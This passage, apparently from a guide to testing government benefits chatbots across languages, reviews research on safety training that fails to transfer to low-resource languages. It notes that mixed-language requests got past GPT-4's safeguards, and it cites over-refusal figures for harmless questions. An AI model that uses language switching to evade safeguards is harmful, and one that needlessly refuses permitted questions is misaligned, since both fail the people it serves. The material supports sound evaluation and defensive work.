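When the models received only basic instructions, their average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. Each model's median score was higher than its average, which means most answers were good and a minority were very bad. The models declined to answer fewer than 1.5% of the questions. Their answers also contained many more claims than the official ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers contained nearly 17 more on average, yet it had the highest average score. The grading model must therefore have marked many of the extra claims as supported by a much shorter text.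 Some of the extra claims were repetitions, but the scores may still be too high.

A test of this size can show an agency which topics a model handles badly and how bad its worst answers are. It does not measure how well a model answers in other languages, because all the imaginary askers write in English, including those who live in Wales. Majithia and colleagues name multilingual questions as future work and note that GOV.UK is fully available in Welsh. The claim about Welsh seems too optimistic, because Government Digital Service's *Welsh language on GOV.UK* states that the service translates pages according to how strongly Welsh speakers need them. For pages without a Welsh version, testers would have to write the expected answers in Welsh themselves.

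The same body runs GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that uses Anthropic's Claude models and answers only from GOV.UK guidance it retrieves. It launched publicly in the GOV.UK app in May 2026, after more than 10,000 people had asked it 26,000 questions in two pilots. Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers, and accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Many of the answers judged inaccurate addressed only part of the question.

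The Government Digital Service does not appear to have published any test of GOV.UK Chat in Welsh. Its official record of how the system works, *GOV.UK Chat*, describes tests of accuracy, completeness and resistance to misuse but doesn't mention Welsh. Neither do its 2026 articles on the pilots, the engineering and the app's design. The agency may have tested the chatbot in Welsh privately, but the 90% figure doesn't show how well it works in Welsh.

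### Audits in other languages

Audits in languages other than English and Spanish are rare, and the few that exist mostly concern news or elections. AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, tested four models on German state elections in 2024, but German is the majority language in Germany. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Talking Points* (2025) compared four chatbots in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian on Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Rutgers researchers had earlier compared ChatGPT's answers about vaccines in English, Spanish and French. Their quality varied significantly between English and Spanish, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *The Importance of Language Equity in Chatbot Responses* (2024).

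All of these languages have plenty of digital text. Nobody seems to have published an audit of how a government chatbot answers questions about benefits when asked in Vietnamese, Haitian Creole or Somali. Machine translation is much worse in Somali than in Spanish, so the 16-point gap in the election study is more likely to be near the low end for other languages than typical of them.

### How to match questions across languages

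An agency that wants to measure its own language gap needs pairs of questions that differ only in language. It can build them in five steps.

1. Collect real questions from call-centre notes, counter staff and community groups, including some first asked in the minority language.
2. Write an answer key from the official rules, listing every fact the person needs, before seeing what the chatbot says.
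3. Have someone who knows both languages and the programme write the second version of each question, with the same facts and the same degree of formality.
4. Put both versions to the chatbot several times, starting a new conversation each time.
5. Grade every answer against the key.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that test questions in different dialects may also differ in formality and profanity, leading a tester to blame the dialect for a problem caused by tone. Using more careful questions, the study found that Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus gave worse answers in minority dialects of English, and that typing errors widened the difference. A translator who cleans up a hurried, misspelled English question would make the Spanish version easier for the chatbot and hide part of the gap in answer quality between the two languages.

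Official vocabulary has a similar effect. *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap* (2026) tested systems that search benefits documents by matching words. They seemed reliable when questions used the agency's terms but failed on the plain language that people type. If the English question says "food stamps" and the translator writes the programme's official name, only the English version tests whether the search handles everyday words. Adding related terms to the question before searching solved part of the problem.

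Question sets also need both narrow and broad questions, because people who don't know that a rule exists can't ask about it directly. Utah asks voters for a four-digit identification number on mail ballots, but officials can check the signature instead. When the election researchers asked about this rule directly, ten of 12 answers mentioned the signature. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the number and only four explained the alternative.

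Matching the questions across languages also lets staff see how consistent a gap is, which they could not do with two unrelated sets. Suppose a chatbot gets 85 of 100 questions right in English and 75 right in Spanish. If it gets 12 questions right only in English and two only in Spanish, it nearly always does worse in Spanish when the results differ, and staff can study those 12 questions for a cause. If it gets 25 right only in English and 15 only in Spanish, the gap is still ten points, but much of it may be random variation.

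### When every statement is true

One answer can be more useful than another even if both are true. Suppose a woman asks whether her brother's wages count towards her SNAP application. The English answer is that they don't count as long as he buys and cooks his own food, and that she should tell the office if this changes. The Spanish answer is only that his wages don't count. Both are correct today. But if the family starts sharing meals, a woman who received the Spanish answer has no reason to think it matters, and she may later have to repay some of her benefits.

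A grader who looked only for false statements would give both answers full marks. The answer key prevents this if it lists the condition and the duty to report a change as separate facts. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a similar approach, with separate criteria for factual accuracy and completeness. Some omissions matter much more than others, so the key should also mark the facts whose absence could cause someone to lose a benefit.

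Answers with the same facts can differ in how easy they are to read. The Spanish version may use long sentences and legal terms where the English uses everyday words. The usual readability formulas compare them poorly because they rely on word and sentence length and are calibrated for English. Spanish words tend to have more syllables, so a plain Spanish answer can score as difficult. A formula designed for Spanish is more reliable, as is asking a few Spanish speakers to read the answer and explain what they would do next.

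Links affect what a reader can do with an answer. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* examined nearly 1,000 AI answers to voters' questions and found that fewer than half sent people to their state's official election site. Testers should also record whether the linked page is in the user's language.

Refusals can hide a language gap altogether. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions that fall within its scope, and 90% of its answers are accurate. If both figures apply to the same questions, the share of users who get an accurate answer is

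0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79

or 79%. Now suppose that it answered only 60% of such questions in Welsh, with the same 90% accuracy. Only 54% of Welsh speakers would get an accurate answer, but an audit that graded only the answers given would report no gap.

A refusal is sometimes the right response, for example when the official guidance does not cover the question. A matched set therefore needs some questions that the guidance cannot answer. These show whether the chatbot says in both languages that it cannot answer, or says so in English but makes up an answer in Welsh.

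## Whether safety training carries over to other languages

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests mostly with English examples, and this training carries over unevenly to other languages. In a test published in October 2026, the best commercial model handled such requests almost as safely in African languages as in English. Small open models often answer requests in Khmer or Amharic that they would refuse in English. But these tests cover only part of what can go wrong with a benefits chatbot, since few of its users want help with anything dangerous and more are likely to be in danger themselves.

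### How models learn to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, after which it can continue almost any text. Developers then train it to act as an assistant by showing it examples of good answers, including refusals of dangerous requests. They also have people or other models compare pairs of answers, and adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Many systems add a guardrail model, a separate model that screens a chatbot's inputs or outputs for harmful content.

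Most of these examples and comparisons are in English. If the model learns from them to refuse requests with a certain meaning, it should refuse those requests in any language it understands, but if it learns to react to certain English phrases, it won't refuse them in other languages.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and concludes that safeguards learned in English do not transfer reliably to other languages. It gives several causes that reinforce one another. Models understand low-resource languages such as Hausa less well, so safety training has less to build on. Few native speakers have compared Hausa answers to provide training data. Most safety tests in low-resource languages are translated from English and can miss local dangers.

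The review also cites evidence that further training in a new language can weaken a model's safeguards, even when the new text is harmless. An agency that pays to have a model adapted to Navajo should therefore repeat its safety tests in English as well.

### How much the language matters

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured refusals by three small open models in 23 languages, using 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language. They used a separate language model to identify which answers were refusals.

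The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most web text, such as English and Polish. They refused 78.9% in seven languages with less, such as Hindi and Greek, and 43.9% in Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba. In those six, Google's Gemma refused 70% and Alibaba's Qwen 29%, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of language. The true refusal rates are probably a little lower, because the judge mislabeled other responses as refusals more often than it missed real ones.

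These models are far smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots. An agency might still choose one, since it can run on the agency's own computers and keep citizens' messages there.

Newer and larger models do much better. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write scenarios set in particular African countries and turn each one into two harmless and two harmful requests. Native speakers checked the results in ten languages, including Amharic, Swahili and Wolof. A model judge then gave each answer separate scores for how well it handled the risk and how good its language was.

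| Model | Handling of risk: African languages | Handling of risk: English | Language quality: African languages | Language quality: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google, open) | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, open) | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The scores are out of 100 and do not measure the share of requests a model refused. The judge was another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have favoured GPT-5.6 Luna's answers. An average over ten languages can also hide a bad result in one of them. But a two-point gap is small, and GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell far more for language quality than for handling risk.

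Google's models also seem to have improved. *LSR* (2026) reports that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35% to 55% in Hausa, Igala, Igbo and Yoruba. The test used 14 requests per language, so one answer changes the rate by about seven points.

Developers' own results for the newest models are harder to apply to a particular language. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable answers to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. The summary has no figures by language, although the card warns that output quality varies by language. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer needless refusals. An agency can't tell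 from an overall improvement whether the model got better or worse in Haitian Creole.

Agencies also normally connect their chatbots directly to a model rather than using the version its developer offers to the public. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where safety instructions accompany every conversation, than through a direct connection without them. The agency or its vendor therefore has to write those instructions and check that they work in each language.

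### Haitian Creole and chatbots that look things up

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested ten models that can fetch web pages before they answer, using seven languages including English and Haitian Creole. The models agreed to fetch a page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and for 67.4% on average in the other six languages. The four commercial models accepted about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but the share of harmful requests they accepted rose from 39% in English to 73% in Igbo.

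A model that has fetched a page can still refuse to help, so the two rates need multiplying. Gemini 2.5 Flash fetched a page for 39.5% of harmful requests in English, and 73.5% of the answers that followed were harmful. In Haitian Creole it fetched one every time, and 44.4% of the answers were harmful. The share of all harmful requests that led to a harmful answer was therefore roughly

English: 0.395 × 0.735 ≈ 29%

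Haitian Creole: 1.00 × 0.444 ≈ 44%

Someone who graded only the answers written after a fetch would conclude that Gemini was safer in Haitian Creole.

A retrieval-grounded government chatbot should do better than this, because its approved documents are unlikely to contain dangerous instructions. Nawal and colleagues also tested models that have since been replaced. Translating only the fetched page, and leaving the request in English, did not consistently increase harmful answers. This suggests that adding Creole pages to an agency's collection is unlikely to weaken the model's safeguards, and the language of the request seems to matter more.

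### Whether models recognise harm that they fail to refuse

A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer may fail to detect that the request is harmful, or detect it and answer anyway. Aziz and colleagues examined the internal workings of their three models to find out which happens.

A model turns each request into a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful requests in the ten languages with the most text, then subtracted the average for harmless requests. The difference is a direction from harmless to harmful, and any new request can be scored by how far along it lies. When the researchers strengthened the component along this direction inside the models, the models refused more requests in low-resource languages, so the direction influences their behavior.

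In low-resource languages, the scores still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, often very well, even where the model refused few of the harmful ones. But harmful requests scored lower than in English. Suppose a model refuses anything that scores above 5. In English, a harmful request scores 8 and a harmless one 2, so the model refuses the first and answers the second. In Khmer, the same requests score 4 and 1. A cut-off of 3 would separate them, but the model still uses the cut-off of 5 that suits English, so it answers both.

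The researchers then set a new cut-off for each low-resource language, using just 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, and made the models act on it. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, so the models still answered about a third of them. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. The fix requires access to the model's internal numbers, so an agency that rents a commercial model cannot use this fix.

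Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found a much weaker signal. Their team, from universities in Africa, Europe and elsewhere, studied Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi in four small open models. For each language they measured how far harmful requests lie from harmless ones along the English refusal direction, and divided this by the same distance in English. For Swahili in Meta's Llama, the result was

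4.73 ÷ 17.32 ≈ 0.27

so about 27% of the English signal survived. That was the exception. In nearly every other pairing of language and model less than 10% survived, and for Hausa in Qwen it was about 1%.

Oppong and colleagues also calculated that the chance of a standard refusal in these languages averaged about 1%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the models use the equivalent English phrases. It also misses refusals worded in unexpected ways, and models that produce broken Twi will rarely produce a standard refusal in Twi.

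Even a small difference in scores can separate harmful requests from harmless ones well if the harmful requests score higher almost every time. This could reconcile much of the evidence, but it cannot explain the result for Amharic in Llama, where Oppong and colleagues found that harmful requests scored slightly lower than harmless ones on average. Aziz and colleagues could still tell the two apart in Amharic, possibly because they derived their direction from ten languages rather than from English alone.

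Whether a model already recognises the harm matters most to developers. If it does, a few dozen examples may fix much of the problem, but otherwise it needs more training in the language. All of this evidence comes from models with at most nine billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may work differently.

### Guardrail models

An agency can use a guardrail model to check a chatbot's answers if the chatbot's own model might not refuse. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested eight guardrail models and seven general ones on conversations from African settings. They started with questions from 155 experts in six countries, including doctors, lawyers and religious leaders. They used language models to turn these questions into rules for an assistant, and into conversations in which the assistant either followed the rules or broke one. They then used Google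 Translate to translate both into ten African languages.

The scores combine precision and recall, as the British CitizenQuery scores do, so a guardrail loses points both for missing violations and for flagging acceptable answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which checks a conversation against rules its operator supplies, scored 97 out of 100 when everything was in English. It scored 85 when the conversation was in an African language and the rules stayed in English, and 78 when the rules were in the African language too. A larger version of the same model dropped to 52 in that last setting. NeMoGuard, a guardrail with fixed rules, scored 37 in English and 1 in African languages.

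Most of the models did better with English rules, so agency staff can write the rules in a language they read and use them to check Swahili conversations without translating them. A few guardrails did better with translated rules, so an agency should try both. General models did at least as well as most of the specialised ones, and DeepSeek-3.1 had the highest score, 81, when everything was in an African language.

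Bad translations may explain some of these drops. Native speakers checked only 20 examples in each of four languages. The researchers discarded text that scored poorly on an automatic measure of translation quality, including everything in Tumbuka. This filtering made the test more reliable, but it probably removed some of the languages and passages in which guardrails would have performed worst.

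A single score also doesn't show whether a guardrail tends to miss harmful requests or flag harmless ones. In the AfriGuard tests, Llama Guard and WildGuard more often missed harmful requests, while most of the others more often flagged harmless ones. Azime and colleagues trained a very small guardrail on African data that performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. Lemofouet and colleagues report that developers in Singapore trained the guardrail LionGuard 2 on local English mixed with other languages, and that it outperformed commercial services but got worse when plainly translated text was added to its training data. The review also cites evidence that, for most low-resource languages, screening an English translation of a message works better than screening the original.

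### Refusing or misreading harmless questions

A system that refuses ordinary questions in one language also fails the people who speak it. Recent commercial models rarely refuse such questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four models in nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu (eight of 400 questions).

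Refusals are much more common when a harmless question contains alarming words. On such questions, *TukaBench* (2026) found refusal rates often near 50%, with no clear difference between English and African languages. Off-topic or incoherent answers, however, were more common in African languages. Benefits questions often contain alarming words. For example, a man may ask whether a drug conviction bars him from food aid, or a woman may ask whether she can apply alone because her husband is violent.

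Some small models refuse harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 39.8% of harmless ones.

For a benefits chatbot, needless refusals could far outnumber dangerous answers. Suppose it receives 10,000 messages a month in a low-resource language, and 20 of them ask for something dangerous. At the average rates for the three small models, it would answer 11 of those 20 and refuse about 980 of the 9,980 harmless messages. Benefits questions may cause fewer refusals than the test questions did, but a stricter guardrail that caught five more dangerous requests could easily turn away hundreds more people.

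An incoherent answer can also pass for a safe one, since it gives no dangerous help. Azime and colleagues found many such answers in African languages. Nawal and colleagues used a model to classify the harmless-looking answers that four small models gave when told to reply in Igbo or Swahili. Only 18% were real refusals, while 79% cited language difficulties or were unusable. If a safety score counts these as successes, it rises as the model's Igbo gets worse. A model that later learns better Igbo may also start to give dangerous answers it could not write before.

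### Harms particular to public services

Nearly all of these experiments test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but a benefits chatbot's worst mistakes are likely to involve people whose requests are harmless.

Suppose a man asking about unemployment benefit adds that his family would be better off without him. A chatbot that only explains the weekly claim form answers his question accurately but misses a sign that he may be suicidal. Refusing to answer would be no better, because he needs a crisis line in his language, and perhaps to speak to a person straight away.

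A chatbot may miss a disclosure of abuse. For example, a woman applying for cash aid might ask whether her husband will see the letters. In the United States, parents who receive federal cash aid usually have to help the state seek child support from the other parent, but can ask to be excused if this would put them in danger. A chatbot that explains only the general rule could prompt her to give officials information that leads her husband to her home.

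A chatbot's wrong advice can put people at legal risk. Someone who falsely claims to be a US citizen can lose the chance of permanent residence and face deportation. If a chatbot confuses "resident" with "citizen" when it explains a form, a lawful resident may unknowingly make that claim. A wrong answer about which income to report could lead to an accusation of fraud.

Published tests cover the first of these harms best. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) tested how five models respond to people in crisis, in six categories: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, substance abuse and risk-taking. It did not test disclosures of abuse or legal risks. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) tested a filter that spots mental-health crises, but only with single, invented messages in English, whereas people often mention a crisis partway through a conversation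 about something else.

| Harm | Closest existing tests | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency | *Between Help and Harm*; Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm | Crises mentioned in passing during a benefits question, especially in minority languages |
| Missed disclosure of abuse | None of the crisis categories above | Recognising abuse, and advice that could reveal a person's whereabouts |
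| Advice that creates a legal risk | Legal questions in UbuntuGuard, set in African countries | The rules of the programme and of immigration law where the person lives |
| Needless refusal | *HealMed*; harmless requests in Aziz and colleagues | Benefits questions that contain alarming words |

The refusal experiments are only indirect evidence about a benefits chatbot. They probably overstate the risk of deliberate misuse, since the chatbot covers a narrow subject, uses approved documents and has few users who mean harm. But they show that a safeguard that works in English can fail in Khmer, and recognising that a person is in danger also depends on understanding what they write. A model that can detect harm in a request without acting on it might also detect that someone is in danger and still continue explaining the form.

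Ordinary questions can lead to dangerous answers. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which an OpenAI model, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. Testing whether the model refuses harmful requests would not have found this problem, because the model gave these answers without being asked for anything harmful.

UbuntuGuard's method fits public services better than its data does, because it checks answers against written rules rather than just counting refusals. An agency could write a rule that the chatbot must give a crisis line before anything else when someone mentions domestic violence, then check whether it does so in every language. The test messages would have to come from people who know how speakers of each language talk about violence. A woman may say only that her husband "gets angry", or use an expression with no English equivalent, and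 a translated list of English disclosures would contain neither.

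## How to test a language that few evaluators speak

An agency that offers a chatbot in Khmer may find only two or three people who read the language well and have time to grade its answers. Some ways of testing need fewer such people, or none. Staff can translate the answers back into English, score them with software, or have another language model grade them. These methods find some errors, but none is yet reliable enough in low-resource languages to replace native speakers. The agency therefore needs to know how many answers its evaluators must grade and how much work the other methods can save them.

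### Translating back into English

Back-translation lets an employee who reads no Khmer check a translation against the English original in seconds. But the text she reads has been translated twice, and the second translation can hide an error in the first or add a new one.

Back-translation could have hidden Virginia's vaccine error. Software can translate *no es necesario* ("not necessary") back into English as "not required", which matches the original wording, so an employee comparing the two would approve the page. Back-translation can also make a correct answer look wrong. If a chatbot correctly tells a woman that her brother's wages don't count, *Su sueldo no cuenta*, the software may misread *su*, which can mean "his" or "your", and return "Your salary does not count". Using a different program to translate back makes it less likely that a second mistake will hide the first, though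 both programs may have been trained on the same text.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested how much back-translation helps. They asked 65 doctors who knew no Chinese whether they would give patients Google's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from real discharge instructions. The doctors first decided without help, then 35 of them saw each sentence translated back into English and the other 30 saw an automatic rating of the translation. Three bilingual doctors had already agreed on how accurate and how dangerous each translation was.

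The doctors who saw back-translations caught more of the most dangerous errors, but those who saw the ratings made better decisions overall, on a measure that gave more weight to decisions they felt confident about. The researchers chose difficult sentences and told the doctors to assume that an interpreter had already explained the instructions to the patient. Both choices make the experiment a poor guide to how many errors staff would catch in ordinary text.

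A table of questions and answers may work better than back-translation alone. Software answers the same questions using the original and then the translation, and sets the answers side by side. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), 73 English speakers who knew no Spanish decided whether Spanish translations were safe to give to a neighbour. Such tables helped them more than highlighted errors or a model's written explanation did. Back-translation also did better than the highlights on a measure of whether people trusted the right translations.

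The renewal notice that lost the word "even" shows why a table might help. A hurried reader could easily overlook the missing word in "You must renew by 10 March if you have not received a letter." But the answer to "I have received a letter. Do I still have to renew?" is clearly yes in the original and not in the translation.

Both experiments used languages that software translates fairly well in each direction. Translating Khmer back into English would add more errors, and staff would waste more time on false alarms. A chatbot that writes directly in Khmer also leaves no English original, so staff would have to compare the back-translation with the answer key. That is a reasonable way to check for a missing deadline, but it won't reveal that the Khmer is so stiff or strange that a reader would give up on it.

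### Automatic quality scores

A common measure called chrF scores a machine's translation by counting how many short sequences of letters it shares with a human one. It suits a chatbot badly, because a correct answer gets a low score if its wording differs from the human-written answer. But it can catch gross failures, such as GPT-5.4's output in the wrong Kurdish language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a review of 33 papers, recommends keeping such measures to catch gross failures.

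Other programs estimate a translation's quality by comparing it with the original, without needing a human translation. Mehandru and colleagues used one of these, COMET, for the ratings in their experiment. It scored each translation between −1 and 1, and the researchers converted the scores into three labels. The bilingual doctors thought nine of the 28 translations carried at least a moderate risk of harm. Of those nine, two were labelled as consistent with the original, five as keeping most of the meaning, and only two as missing significant parts.

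Programs like COMET are trained to predict overall quality, so they can miss a single dangerous word. Setting them up also takes some of a speaker's time. To decide which scores should get which label, the researchers had a bilingual doctor judge 125 other sentences, and an agency would need to repeat that work for each new language.

### Model judges

A model judge, a language model that grades another system's answers, can score thousands of them overnight. It can also apply a detailed answer key, which the translation metric COMET cannot. But the languages with the fewest human evaluators are often the ones that models handle worst, so the judge may miss the same errors that the chatbot makes.

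Researchers have rarely checked how well models judge answers in low-resource languages. Of the 33 papers in the 2026 review, 23 compared a model judge with people or with known correct answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a judge for five languages and checked it only in English. Eight papers made no such comparison, and three of those used judges to grade answers in low-resource languages. No paper covered an indigenous language of the Americas, so the review offers no direct evidence to an agency that wants a model to grade answers in Navajo.

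Researchers often measure agreement between graders with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge passes 92 of 100 answers, a native speaker accepts 84, and the two agree on 88. If each had handed out the same number of passes at random, they would still have agreed on about 79%, since

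0.92 × 0.84 + 0.08 × 0.16 ≈ 0.786

Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.786) ÷ (1 − 0.786), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Raw agreement is as high as 88% mainly because both graders accept most answers.

One study in the review found that models judged inconsistently across 25 languages, with an average kappa of about 0.3 and the worst results in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor more multilingual training directly improved consistency. Another study found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did when the people disagreed, especially in low-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin alphabet. A model that scores too generously only in Khmer would make the gap between Khmer and English look smaller than it is.

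### Community evaluators in India

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with native speakers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The project ran from June to August 2025 and tested how well language models answer health questions.

The team first interviewed five Indian health organisations, four of which had already launched chatbots, about what people ask and what a good answer looks like. Then 15 native speakers, five per language, wrote 810 questions on topics from those interviews, including some that a translated English test would have missed. One Malayalam speaker asked whether women who often wear jeans at night are less likely to have children, and a Kannada speaker with dengue asked whether eating papaya leaves would help.

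The researchers put all 810 questions to three models, with the same instructions and word limit. Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, graded the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for each and recorded a voice note explaining why. They also compared answers in pairs and picked the better one. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M, did the same grading.

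The model judges gave almost every answer close to full marks, while the native speakers used more of the scale and penalised missing information and small factual errors. Each judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the native speakers' scores, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The two judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other, so agreement between two model judges is weak evidence that either is right.

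The judges were more useful for ranking. Their average scores put the three models in broadly the same order as the native speakers' scores. But in head-to-head comparisons of the best two, native speakers preferred Qwen3 while GPT-4o's judgments favored Sarvam-M, so an agency relying on GPT-4o to choose between them would have picked the model native speakers liked less.

The figure of 0.13 may make the judges look worse than they are. A judge that gives nearly every answer the same mark can't correlate strongly with anything, even if most of those marks are fair. The evaluators also said accuracy was hard to assess, and people who rely on a general impression may not agree much with one another either. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one may do better in Malayalam, but an agency would have to check that with Malayalam speakers.

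### MATRI's layers of tests

In *MATRI*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and newborns in English, Hindi and Assamese, a language of north-east India. They had few experts, so they tested each part of the system separately and saved the experts for work nobody else could do.

| What the team tested | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
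| Recognising emergencies | 150 patient profiles by experts, turned into questions in each language | Sent 239 of 270 urgent cases to care, and 24 of 180 others |
| Finding the right passages | 100 questions generated by a model | At least one useful passage in the top ten for 88% |
| Whole answers, graded by a model judge | 781 real questions from users | Average of 1.39 for correctness, from 1 (best) to 3 |
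| Answers and emergency decisions, graded by experts | 59 answers and 17 decisions to send a standard message | 15 of the 17 decisions right |
| Use in practice | About 30,000 users, assigned at random to MATRI or an older chatbot | 57% more messages per user with MATRI |

Separate tests showed where the system failed. It recognised that the user needed care in 97% of immediate emergencies but only 80% of cases that needed attention the same day. Of the 45 immediate emergencies tested in each language, it caught all 45 in English, 44 in Hindi and 42 in Assamese. Those differences are small enough to be chance, but an agency should worry that the system missed more emergencies in Hindi and Assamese than in English. The system also needed to find more than one useful passage per question, because the average question had six or seven, but the top ten results contained only 43% of them.

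The team found one fault only by testing whole answers. When they added expert-written emergency messages, the judge's scores for replying in the user's language got worse, because the messages were at first only in English. A Hindi speaker who described heavy bleeding could have triggered the right message but been unable to read it, and a test of emergency detection alone would have counted that as a success.

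The team chose Google's Gemini Pro to grade answers by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo because models tend to rate their own writing more highly. An early version of this judge agreed with the experts only 68.3% of the time. It gave low marks to "I don't know" answers, rewarded fluent but unsupported claims, and treated Indian medical guidelines as mistakes. The researchers then gave it the passages the chatbot had retrieved and instructed it to check the claims against them, which substantially improved its agreement with the experts. A model judging answers about benefits could similarly apply another state's income limit, so evaluators should give it the answer key and the current rule.

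Three experts then graded the 59 answers, with at least two grading most of them. For correctness, weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.31 between the judge and the experts and 0.45 among the experts. For quality of communication, it was 0.05 and 0.14. The experts barely agreed on what good communication was, so the judge had no clear standard to meet. The sample was also too small to show whether the judge was worse at grading Assamese than English.

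The live trial measured how much people used the chatbot, not whether its answers were right. The team also launched with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not the model it had tested most thoroughly. An agency that switches models should repeat at least the emergency tests in every language, since those tests need no new expert work once the questions exist.

### Recruiting, training and paying evaluators

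Very few people read Khmer, read English and know the benefits rules, but two people can share the work of grading a Khmer answer. Programme staff write the answer key in English, and a bilingual person, who needs no knowledge of food aid, marks which of the listed facts the Khmer answer conveys, omits or contradicts. The Indian researchers chose not to write model answers, partly because health questions often have no single right answer, but questions about who counts as part of a household usually have one.

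Community organisations are a good place to look for evaluators, but they have little time. The five in India were willing to help but could each manage only a few hour-long sessions. They worked unpaid, though Hamna and colleagues plan to pay such groups as the project grows. Interpreters and university language departments are other possible sources. Evaluators can work from anywhere, but someone in Phnom Penh may not know what Cambodian Americans call food stamps.

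The people easiest to recruit may not resemble the people who will use the service. The 15 question writers in India were between 19 and 36 years old, all but one had studied beyond high school, and all used chatbots regularly. A woman of 70 who left school at 12 would ask different questions and have trouble with different words. An agency can pay a community group to collect questions from people like her, even if those people don't want to grade answers.

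Training affects the questions evaluators write. The writers in India found it hard at first to invent questions and needed examples, but the examples also steered them. After seeing one about snakebite, several wrote about rat bites. They tended to write calm requests for information rather than urgent ones, so an agency should add questions from call-centre notes. Real chatbot logs need some care. The team had 260 logged questions translated into each language, then left them out of the test because many made no sense outside the original conversation.

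Evaluators should write test messages the way they normally type, including any mixing of languages. This matters for testing safety as well as accuracy. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which mixed-language requests got past GPT-4's safeguards about 40% of the time.

The Indian evaluators were reluctant to criticise at first, until they understood that they were not being evaluated themselves. Immigrants who depend on an agency for benefits may have stronger reasons to be polite about its chatbot. The agency should tell them plainly that it wants to hear about faults, and have someone other than their caseworker collect the grades.

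The Indian workers earned 10 rupees (about 12 US cents) for each question they wrote and 20 for each grading task. Paying by the task makes costs predictable but rewards people for hurrying, especially on long answers. Hourly pay is probably safer for a small test. If two people each grade 200 answers and spend six minutes on each, the work takes 40 hours per language. At $50 an hour, that costs $2,000, far less than most government software.

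An evaluator who speaks one dialect may mark a good answer as wrong because it uses another region's words, or accept an answer that half the users would find odd. The 2026 review recommends recording which groups the evaluators come from and how well they know both the language and the subject. Before recruiting evaluators for Mixteco, the agency has to find out which variants its users speak. In India, the native speakers' grades varied about one and a half times as much in Malayalam as in Hindi. Hamna and colleagues suggest that the Malayalam may have been more ambiguous or less familiar to the evaluators.

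A random sample will contain few questions in a variety that few people speak. If one user in ten speaks it, 200 answers will include about 20 for those users. With 20 answers and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. It is better to grade, say, 100 answers in that variety and 100 in the main one, report the two results separately, and weight them by the number of users to get an overall figure. If the chatbot scores 90% in the main variety and 60% in the other, overall accuracy is

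0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%

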